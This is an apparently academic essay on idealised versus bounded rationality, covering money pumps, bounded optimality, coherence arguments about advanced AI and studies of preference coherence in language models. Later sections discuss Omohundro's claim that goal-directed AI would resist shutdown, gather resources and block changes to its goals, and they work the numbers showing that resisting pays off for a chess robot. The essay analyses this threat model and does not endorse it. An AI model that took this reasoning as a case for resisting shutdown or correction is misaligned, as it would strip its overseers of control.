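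1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. It never falls short, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must eventually be at least x in every round.
2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests earn about 0.5 on average, so it must eventually stop rejecting this hypothesis too. The same is true of promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so its estimate must approach at least 0.5.
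3. Since the agent does not overestimate, it must actually earn these amounts on average. The only way to do so is to take the sure payment in almost every round where x is above 0.5 and the digit in almost every round where x is below 0.5.

The theory also handles the offer involving the agent's own program, in which one option pays a certain 1/2 and the other pays 1 only if the program picks the certain 1/2. If the agent faces this offer in every round, a hypothesis that recommends the certain 1/2 and promises 1/2 is always accurate. The reward from following a hypothesis that recommends the other option and promises 1 always falls short by 1, because that option pays nothing when the agent takes it. If the agent tests this second hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and takes the certain 1/2 in all other rounds, its average reward is about 0.495 after 1,024 rounds and 0.49999 after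 a million.

A causal decision theorist could object that the other option would have yielded a reward of 1 in every round where the agent didn't take it. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory assigns no reward to options the agent doesn't take, so their agent never has to reconcile its choice with that fact. This removes the contradiction, but someone who thinks a rational choice depends on what the alternatives would have yielded will think the theory answers a different question.

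These guarantees also apply only in the limit, so the agent may bet badly on the first million digits it meets. It also considers only the reward in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later ones. When two such agents play each other, they can settle into any pattern that gives each at least what it could secure alone, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Like reflective oracles, the theory is therefore consistent for agents that reason about each other, but it rules out fewer outcomes.

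### The best program for a given machine

Oesterheld and colleagues deny that any theory could specify, for every possible problem, how an agent should best use, say, ten hours on a particular computer. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian instead fix both the machine and the environment in advance. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well in that environment as any other program the machine could run.

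They contrast this with two other standards. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds what would have been the best choice when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel rational agent chooses the best combination of thought and action, but working out how best to think also takes time, and may be harder than the original problem.

Their main illustration is an automated mail-sorting facility. In a simplified version, a letter arrives every five seconds. A quick program reads an address in one second and is right 80% of the time, while a careful program takes 20 seconds and is right 99% of the time. The careful program is closer to the ideal on each letter it reads, but the quick program is better for this machine because the careful one can read only one letter in four and so sorts only about 25% of the mail correctly.

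Bounded optimality can't be contradictory if the machine can run only finitely many programs, because at least one of them must do at least as well as every other. It also gives a simple answer to the offer involving the agent's own program. A deterministic program earns 1/2 if it takes the certain 1/2 and nothing if it takes the other option, so the best one takes the certain 1/2.

Unlike the other two theories, this one applies to agents with limited time. The difficulty is that finding the best program may take far more computing power than running it. Russell and Subramanian show how to find it for some simple machines. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does as well on hard enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

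Limits on computing can also change a result completely. Players with unlimited computing power defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. But Russell and Subramanian report a theorem by Abraham Neyman that mostly cooperative play is an equilibrium if each player is a finite automaton whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. A player with two states can't count to 1,000, so it can't cooperate for 999 rounds and then defect in the last. Cooperation can remain an equilibrium when players have much more memory than this, so their memory may grow a great deal without bringing their play any closer to the ideal result.

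### Thinking about how to think

An agent with limited time has to choose how to decide as well as what to do. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) discusses two puzzles that result.

Suppose someone needs a hotel room for a conference. She uses a method called satisficing and decides to take the first room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She passes over an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and books a barely adequate one for $149. Her method seems rational, because comparing every room would take too long, but her booking seems irrational. In 1921 Frank Knight accepted that it can be rational to be irrational when the time and effort of thinking outweigh its benefits. Thorstad expects most philosophers to find this too paradoxical.

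Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of bounded rationality, held that behaviour is rational in the relevant sense when it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, the booking is rational after all. Thorstad objects that the view implies the same verdict on an act, the deliberation behind it and the choice of how to deliberate, even when only one of them is at fault. His example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many intelligent people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Evidence suggests they know they may be mistaken, so they seem to be monitoring their own thinking, yet something has still gone wrong.

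Thorstad proposes judging methods and acts separately. On this view, the hotel guest used a rational method that led to an irrational booking. This seems right, and it gives the idealised theory a more limited role. Expected utility could remain a standard for acts, while something like bounded optimality became a standard for methods.

The other puzzle is a regress. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement can also choose how to think about that decision, how to choose a way of thinking about it, and so on. Some theorists have proved that these ever-larger decision problems converge, typically after uncountably many steps. But a person who faced the problem they converge to would be even less realistic than the original ideal agent. Judging each level separately may help here too, because then no single decision problem has to include every level.

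### Getting closer to coherence

Even if nobody can be fully coherent, it may be worth getting closer. The philosopher Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, argues that reducing incoherence in the right way brings measurable benefits at every step. Suppose the wine grower has a credence of 0.8 that it will hail and 0.6 that it won't. The nearest coherent credences are 0.6 and 0.4. If she moves straight towards them, she becomes more accurate whatever the weather, and loses less to a bookmaker who sells her a $1 ticket on each claim:

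| Credence in hail | Credence in no hail | Sure loss | Squared error if it hails | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 40 cents | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 20 cents | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | None | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The direction of the change matters, because keeping her credence of 0.8 in hail and cutting the other to 0.2 would make her coherent but raise her error from 0.80 to 1.28 if it didn't hail. The right direction is easy to find for two claims, but for thousands of claims with complicated logical connections, finding it can mean solving the same kind of intractable problem that prevented her from being coherent.

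Staffel's argument is about a single ideal. But when an agent falls short of several ideals, getting closer to one of them can make things worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, it may do better by departing from some of the others too.

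Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.45 in hail, but the grower's credence is only 0.2. She follows a cautious rule of thumb and picks today whenever her credence in hail is above 0.1. As before, an early crop has a utility of 60, a full crop 90 and a ruined crop 10.

| Her credence in hail | How she chooses | What she does | Expected utility, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Rule of thumb | Picks today | 60 |
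| 0.2 | Maximises expected utility | Waits | 54 |
| 0.45 | Maximises expected utility | Picks today | 60 |

With a credence of 0.2, she thinks waiting is worth 74. If she gives up the rule of thumb without correcting her credence, she satisfies one more requirement of rationality but makes a worse choice, because the rule was compensating for her optimism. An adviser who can correct only one fault should therefore correct the credence.

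It can also be unclear what counts as closer to the ideal. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, describes a diner who slightly prefers aubergine to Xi'an noodles. The diner then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which are similar to Xi'an noodles but not as good, and orders the Xi'an noodles. On one model, the diner has fixed, orderly preferences but only a vague sense of what they are, and comparing the two kinds of noodles gives some evidence of how good the Xi'an noodles are. On another model, the diner's preferences are just tendencies to favour one dish or another, so adding a dish to the menu has changed them. The two models use the same mathematics and predict the same orders, but the diner's preferences are ideal only on the first. We can't use the ideal theory to determine which model is right.

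### Ruling things out

These comparisons with the ideal assume that people have credences that could become more coherent. Greco takes seriously an objection from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argues that human belief is all-or-nothing because finite beings would find it too complicated to use probabilities extensively. If Harman is right, an ideal for credences may be no more useful to us than a theory of perfect flapping flight is to someone designing a fixed-wing aeroplane.

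Greco thinks people can use probabilities if they apply them to a small enough problem. This means giving up regularity, the principle that forbids a credence of 0 in any coherent hypothesis. David Lewis defended regularity by arguing that someone who starts with a credence of 0 in a claim, and learns by conditionalisation, will never believe the claim whatever the evidence. This is a good reason for an agent with unlimited computing power to accept the principle. But a limited agent that tried to keep every possibility open would have too many to consider, since 20 independent yes-or-no questions already produce about a million combinations.

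Greco illustrates the difficulty with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, without realising that this will bring the bomb out too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its acts. The bomb goes off when this robot has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing them when the bomb explodes.

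On Greco's account, a sensible agent first picks out a small set of possibilities that seem to matter, then assigns probabilities to them. The grower might consider hail, rain and the price of grapes, and leave out the possibility that her vineyard is an illusion. She shows open-mindedness by choosing these possibilities well. Greco admits that choosing them is hard to formalise. This is a serious gap, because the robots failed at this stage. But he is right that regularity would not help them. A limited agent that tried to follow it would show a lack of humility about its own powers.

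The algorithm in *Logical Induction* shows that an agent can violate regularity without being closed-minded. On any given day, it gives a credence above 0 to only finitely many claims. But it can later raise a credence from 0, which conditionalisation does not allow. In the limit, it gives a credence above 0 to every claim that the theorems do not rule out.

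## Expected utility and coherence in arguments about AI agents

Some researchers use the theory of ideal agents to predict how future AI systems will behave. They argue that an advanced system will act as if it maximised expected utility, because others could exploit it if it didn't. Most critics accept that such an agent is possible and deny only that we have good reason to expect one.

### The argument from exploitation

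Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, describes tendencies that he expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless their designers counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a short version of the reasoning, which has four steps:

1. An agent that doesn't behave as if it maximised expected utility is open to exploitation. It can lose resources and gain nothing that it values in return.
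2. Competitors in a market, or in evolution, put pressure only on the weaknesses that they are currently exploiting. A system that can rewrite itself will look for every possible weakness.
3. It will have a reason to remove each one, unless doing so costs too much.
4. In the limit, it will behave as a rational economic agent.

Omohundro concludes from this that a robot that cares only about playing chess would resist attempts to switch it off, because it can't play when it is off. It would also try to acquire resources and to stop anyone from changing its utility function.

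His example of a weakness is a circular preference. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, wasting time and fuel. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such cases to argue that circular preferences are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a story set in 1955, in which a university has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 (contract C), because it pays so much more. Suppose there is also an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B). He prefers A to B and B to C, because a higher rank matters more to him than $500. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract:

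| He holds | The dean offers | Why he accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | It pays $1,000 more | $20 |
| C | B | The higher rank is worth more than $500 | $40 |
| B | A | The higher rank is worth more than $500 | $60 |

He ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

He could escape by looking ahead and refusing the first change, but he would still lose money on a different offer. Suppose he can pay $20 and sign A at once. If he doesn't, the dean will let him either sign B or go on to a free choice between C and A. He knows he would choose C at the end, so in the middle he would be choosing between B and C, and would sign B. At the start he is therefore choosing between B and A less $20, and he pays the $20. Yet if he had waited, he could have signed A without paying. This is backward induction, but he has to predict only his own choices.

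Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, defends expected utility in a similar way in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A reviewer stresses that Yudkowsky never mentions von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and thinks that people who know only that theorem misunderstand the debate. The theorem is about agents who satisfy its axioms and doesn't show what will happen to an agent who violates them.

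### Objections to the argument

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is too easy to satisfy. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his reasoning. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so we can't infer that a system has goals just because it maximises a utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences.

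We could excuse the professor in the same way. If his utility depends on the whole history of trades, he may enjoy doing business with the dean and think it worth $60. We can fault an agent for being money-pumped only if we already know what the agent's preferences are about.

The *Comment* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to make a connection is to restrict what utility can depend on. If a robot's utility depends only on how many games of chess it wins, most behaviour, including twitching, fails to maximise it. Omohundro's predictions then become plausible, but they come mainly from the restriction rather than from coherence.

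Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards having goals, even if they don't guarantee that a system will have them. This seems right for a system that already has several conflicting aims about the world. If it removes the conflicts, it will probably pursue some of those aims more consistently. But a robot that only twitches has no conflicts to remove, so the pressure would not give it any goals.

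In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step of the argument. Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Savage's theorem, for example, doesn't state that an agent who violates its axioms will lose anything.

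The main gap concerns completeness. Suppose a hospital's purchasing system prefers a scanner with a warranty to the same scanner without one, but has no preference between either of them and an ambulance. This isn't indifference, because a system that was indifferent between the ambulance and the scanner without the warranty would prefer the scanner with the warranty to the ambulance. Now suppose the system swaps the scanner with the warranty for the ambulance, then swaps the ambulance for the scanner without the warranty. Its preferences allow both swaps, but it ends up with something worse than it started with.

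Thornley's solution is that the agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Once the system has given up the scanner with the warranty, it must refuse the scanner without it. The system then avoids the loss without deciding how scanners compare with ambulances.

A defender of completeness could answer that the rule makes the system act as if it had complete preferences, because after the first swap it treats the ambulance as better than the scanner without the warranty. But if the system had started with the ambulance, it could have accepted that scanner. We may be able to find a utility function that fits what the system did, but we couldn't have worked it out beforehand from the system's preferences. This matters because the argument was supposed to help us predict what AI systems will do.

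One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replies that the theorems Thornley discusses are obviously relevant to coherence, whatever we call them. The commenter finds completeness reasonable, and challenges Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system that lacks it and doesn't seem very dumb. One candidate is a system that learned to imitate human values, which might copy the gaps in them. Another is a system that might recognise when a situation was unlike anything in its training and fall back on a default, whatever trade-off someone offered it. Thornley has also proposed incomplete preferences as a safety measure, since a system with no preference about when it shuts down has no reason to spend resources preventing shutdown.

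Harris summarises a paper in which the philosopher Adam Bales rejects three claims the argument needs: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict how agents that maximise expected utility will behave. Thornley objects to the second claim, and Shah's objection casts doubt on the third.

The first claim is doubtful because removing a weakness takes resources, as Omohundro recognises. People can be exploited in many ways, yet they run companies and governments. A system that loses a few cents a year through a rare inconsistency may have better uses for its computing power than looking for it. *AI prediction case study 5* adds that the expected-utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. It also cites people who have no desire to improve themselves as evidence against Omohundro's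 model.

These objections could succeed even if the ideal agent were consistent, and the consistency objection could succeed even if exploitation did push AI systems towards the ideal. The consistency objection applies to Omohundro's final step, where he describes what a system will be like in the limit. As the growing spheres showed, a series can approach a value even if there is no possible object at the end of it. Successive AI systems could likewise become harder to exploit even if none could ever be the ideal agent.

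### What each claim requires

How much of the ideal is in doubt depends on what someone claims about AI agents. Five common claims need different idealisations:

| Claim about an AI agent | Idealisation | Is it contradictory? | Is there a consistent, realistic version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It avoids sure losses when it trades a finite set of options | Complete and transitive preferences over those options | No | Yes, a system that ranks the options and keeps to the ranking |
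| It has one stable utility function | The same complete preferences at all times and in all contexts | Not for finite gambles, though unbounded utility can cause contradictions in infinite ones | Yes, systems with incomplete or changing preferences, but they need not act like a maximiser |
| It is logically omniscient | Certainty of every logical truth | Not by itself, but no computer can satisfy it | Yes, logical inductors, but with no useful guarantee of how soon they become nearly coherent |
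| It has a complete model of a world that contains it | A model that covers everything, including the agent and its choices | Yes, if the agent is smaller than the world or acts against its own predictions | Only in part, since agents can have incomplete models but no accepted theory explains how they should choose |
| It plays perfectly against equally ideal agents | Each agent predicts the others exactly | Yes, in games such as matching pennies, and more widely if the agents are computers | Only in part, since reflective oracles make such players consistent but no computer can be one |

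The first claim is the safest. A program can rank 500 options with about 4,500 comparisons, and preferences that follow that ranking can't form a circle. When options combine many features, there may be too many to rank one by one, but the program can still avoid circles by scoring each feature and adding up the scores.

The fourth claim fails because an agent can't have a different state of memory for each possible state of the world. An agent with 100 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different states. If the rest of the world contains just 10 more bits, the world as a whole can be in 1,024 times as many states. More memory would not help, because the memory is part of the world too.

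Omohundro's warning that a chess robot would resist being switched off assumes much less than ideal rationality. Suppose the robot will win 5 more games if it lets someone switch it off tonight. If it spends the time resisting instead, it has a 5% chance of staying on and winning another 10,000 games. Resisting is worth 500 games on average, so it would still be the better choice if the robot's estimate of the chance were nearly a hundred times too high. The robot needs a fairly stable goal and rough estimates, but not logical omniscience or a complete model of the world. Shah's objection is relevant to the separate question of whether AI systems will have such goals.

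Predictions about how advanced AI systems will deal with each other are less secure. The claim that these systems will always reach an equilibrium, or always find a way to cooperate, relies on the idealisation in the last row. Consistent versions of that idealisation lead to different predictions, as in the earlier example of the prisoner's dilemma between identical copies.

### Whether to solve the ideal problem first

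Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that we need to know what an ideal decision procedure would be to build advanced AI systems that we can trust. They didn't expect any real system to carry out this procedure. A real system has to use shortcuts, but it is hard to tell whether a shortcut is good without knowing what it is meant to approximate. They also argued that neither causal nor evidential decision theory was a suitable ideal.

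Soares has compared the problem to chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. No computer could do this, and none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. But programmers knew from the start what they were trying to approximate. The comparison supports idealising when the ideal is consistent and real cases approach it. Chess meets both conditions, since the game is finite and a deep enough search would find a perfect move.

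In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argued that real agents face problems different in kind from those of a chess program. The program stands outside its game. It can affect the board only by making moves, and nothing on the board can change it. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and so is smaller than that world. They divide the resulting problems into four groups: how the agent should choose, how it can model something larger than itself, how it can create a successor it can trust, and how it can stop its own parts from working against it.

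Their best-known example is a choice between $5 and $10. The agent knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what it will get if it takes each amount and then takes whichever one the proof favours. Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." The agent can then go wrong as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof and the agent finds it. The agent takes the $5.
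2. The first half of S is then true. So is the second half, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever the part after "if" is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that S then does have a proof.
4. If the agent searches for long enough and finds this proof before one that favours the $10, it takes the $5.

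The agent makes no logical mistake, and giving it more time only makes it more likely to find the proof. The problem arises because the agent has to consider what would happen if it did something that its program does not do. Theorists can avoid this question for an agent outside the world by treating its action as an input they can vary.

The two positions are closer than they look. The agent in this example is also idealised, because it has as much time as it needs. Soares and Fallenstein also thought that an ideal theory would have to explain what would happen if a program acted differently. Both pairs can agree that unlimited computing power is often a useful simplification. Placing the agent outside the world is more like what Hooker called a degenerate idealisation, because it removes the structure that produces the problem. The chess comparison is therefore a good argument for ignoring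 limits on computing at first, but not for ignoring the fact that the agent is part of the world.

### Preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how coherent 23 large language models are, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes, asked which it preferred, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always chose the first option would appear to have no preference.

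They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies at random around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given number. If x has an average of 1 and y an average of 0, for instance, and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

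These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes were circular less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. As models got larger, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average of the utilities of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

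Their format may have produced some of this coherence. A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot express indifference or decline to compare the options. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings did not hold up when they let a language model answer that it was indifferent. In a separate experiment, they gave five models survey questions and changed only the order of the possible answers or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. A forced choice is especially unsuitable for testing completeness, the axiom that Thornley disputes, because it makes the model choose whether or not it has a preference.

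*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models were consistent in some ways and inconsistent in others when choosing between portfolios. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. But when two options were nearly identical, several models favoured one position on the page. On a scale where 1 means treating identical options alike, one version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.836 and Gemma 4 scored 0. The models also violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change how someone compares the first two.

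Results are worse when the questions are harder to put on one scale. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, of the kind software might use to learn what a customer would pay. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each faced 12 sets of moral dilemmas. Only 36 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a single ranking of moral principles, and no model gave answers that fitted one in all 12 sets.

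### One noisy ranking or several

A model could give an inconsistent answer because it randomly slips from a single ranking or because it switches between rankings. Switching can produce cyclic choices even when each ranking is transitive. Suppose a model ranks three options A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A a third of the time, and C > A > B the rest of the time. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Voting theorists have long known that majority preferences can form cycles in the same way.

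Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that language models often have inconsistent preferences. They gave seven models four tasks, each with 50 items. In one task, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers varied the wording and order of the questions and still found more inconsistency than a single ranking with random noise would explain.

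Chawla and colleagues' statistical test does not directly refute Mazeika and colleagues, because it assumes that the noise is the same for every item. In *Utility Engineering*, each outcome has its own variance. Suppose A and B have average utilities of 1 and 0.5 and hardly vary, while C has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. A model would almost always choose A over B, but would choose A over C only 63% of the time. The test would count this as a violation, although the averages rank A above B and B above C. A circle of preferences like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence against a single ranking, because no set of averages can place each of three options above the next and the last above the first.

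Chawla and colleagues suggest that the different rankings represent different value systems that a model picked up in training. But they also found several rankings in factual tasks. It took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to explain how one model, OLMo 3 7B, compared the populations of American cities, although only one ranking is correct. Some of the rankings may therefore come from inconsistent rules of thumb rather than values.

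Newer and larger models were not consistently closer to a single ranking either. One ranking was enough to explain Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, while explaining those of the smaller Gemma 3 12B took about two. But explaining which jokes Gemma 4 31B judged funnier took about three rankings, compared with one for Gemma 3 12B.

### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

Even a consistent set of answers may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the utility measurements with seven models, and their fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The models learned that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best in a competition.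 Other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. The table leaves out ties:

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to make an effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" (or translator and so on) | 61.2% |
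| A harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could produce better or worse work, but the chance of getting an outcome they ranked highly made no reliable difference to its quality. This doesn't contradict the result about paintings in a museum fire, since naming a favourite is much more like answering a survey than working for a reward is. But Omohundro's argument depends on preferences that an agent will work to satisfy. A chess robot that said it preferred winning but made no effort to win would not resist shutdown in order to play more games.

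Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of incoherence. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into a consistent part and a part that varied from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

They measure incoherence as variance divided by error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1. This does not test whether a model satisfies the expected-utility axioms, since a model could have circular preferences and still give the same answers every time.

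Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. The effect of size depended on the task. Within one family of models, larger ones were more coherent on easy questions but no more coherent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest ones. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

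The researchers expect that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure of incoherence gives only limited support for this because it is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance. If a small model has an error of 0.4, of which 0.1 is variance, its incoherence is 25%. A larger model with an error of 0.1, of which 0.06 is variance, is more accurate and varies less, but its incoherence is 60% because its consistent errors have shrunk faster than its variance. The tests also used tasks with known right answers, and models such as Sonnet 4 and o4-mini that newer ones have since overtaken.

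Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that only a vanishingly small proportion of the ways a complicated system could behave consist of optimising one fixed goal, so they don't expect AI systems to do this without considerable effort. Omohundro could reply that self-improving systems would make the effort themselves, but his argument assumes that they already care enough about some goal to do so.

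### From nearly coherent to ideal

The preference tests are relevant mainly to the first two claims in the table of idealisations. Ranking 500 outcomes doesn't require knowing every logical truth, representing a world that includes oneself, or predicting another ideal agent. Better scores on these tests therefore don't support the claims whose assumptions are contradictory or impossible for a computer to satisfy.

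Even for the first claim, the meaning of "nearly coherent" depends on who is trying to exploit the system. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a model with circles in 1% of them has about 207,000 circles. If it receives offers at random and loses a cent each time it goes round a circle, it loses an average of a hundredth of a cent per group of three. This loss approaches zero as circles become rarer. But an opponent who searches for circles needs to find only one, and can use it repeatedly until the model detects this. Reducing the number of circles from 207,000 to 10 may make that opponent's search longer without reducing the eventual loss.

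Progress on one measure can also accompany a decline on another. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later. They found that, as models became more capable, their answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. On a hyperbolic curve, a payment t months away is worth its amount divided by 1 + kt. Suppose k is 0.1 and a system can have $1,000 on some date or $1,080 a month later:

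| Time until the first payment | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,080 a month later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $455 | $470 | Wait for $1,080 |
| None | $1,000 | $982 | Take $1,000 |

A year in advance, the system would pay $10 to exchange the $1,000 for the later $1,080. A year later, it would pay another $10 to switch back. It would have spent $20 to end up with the original $1,000. With exponential discounting, its preference would not reverse, because each month's delay would reduce a payment's value by the same proportion.

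Mazeika and colleagues asked only about payments now and later, so they did not observe such a reversal. A system that remembered its earlier decision might also stick to it. But if larger models applied the same discount curve each time someone asked them, they would still be vulnerable to this money pump, despite having fewer circular preferences than smaller models.
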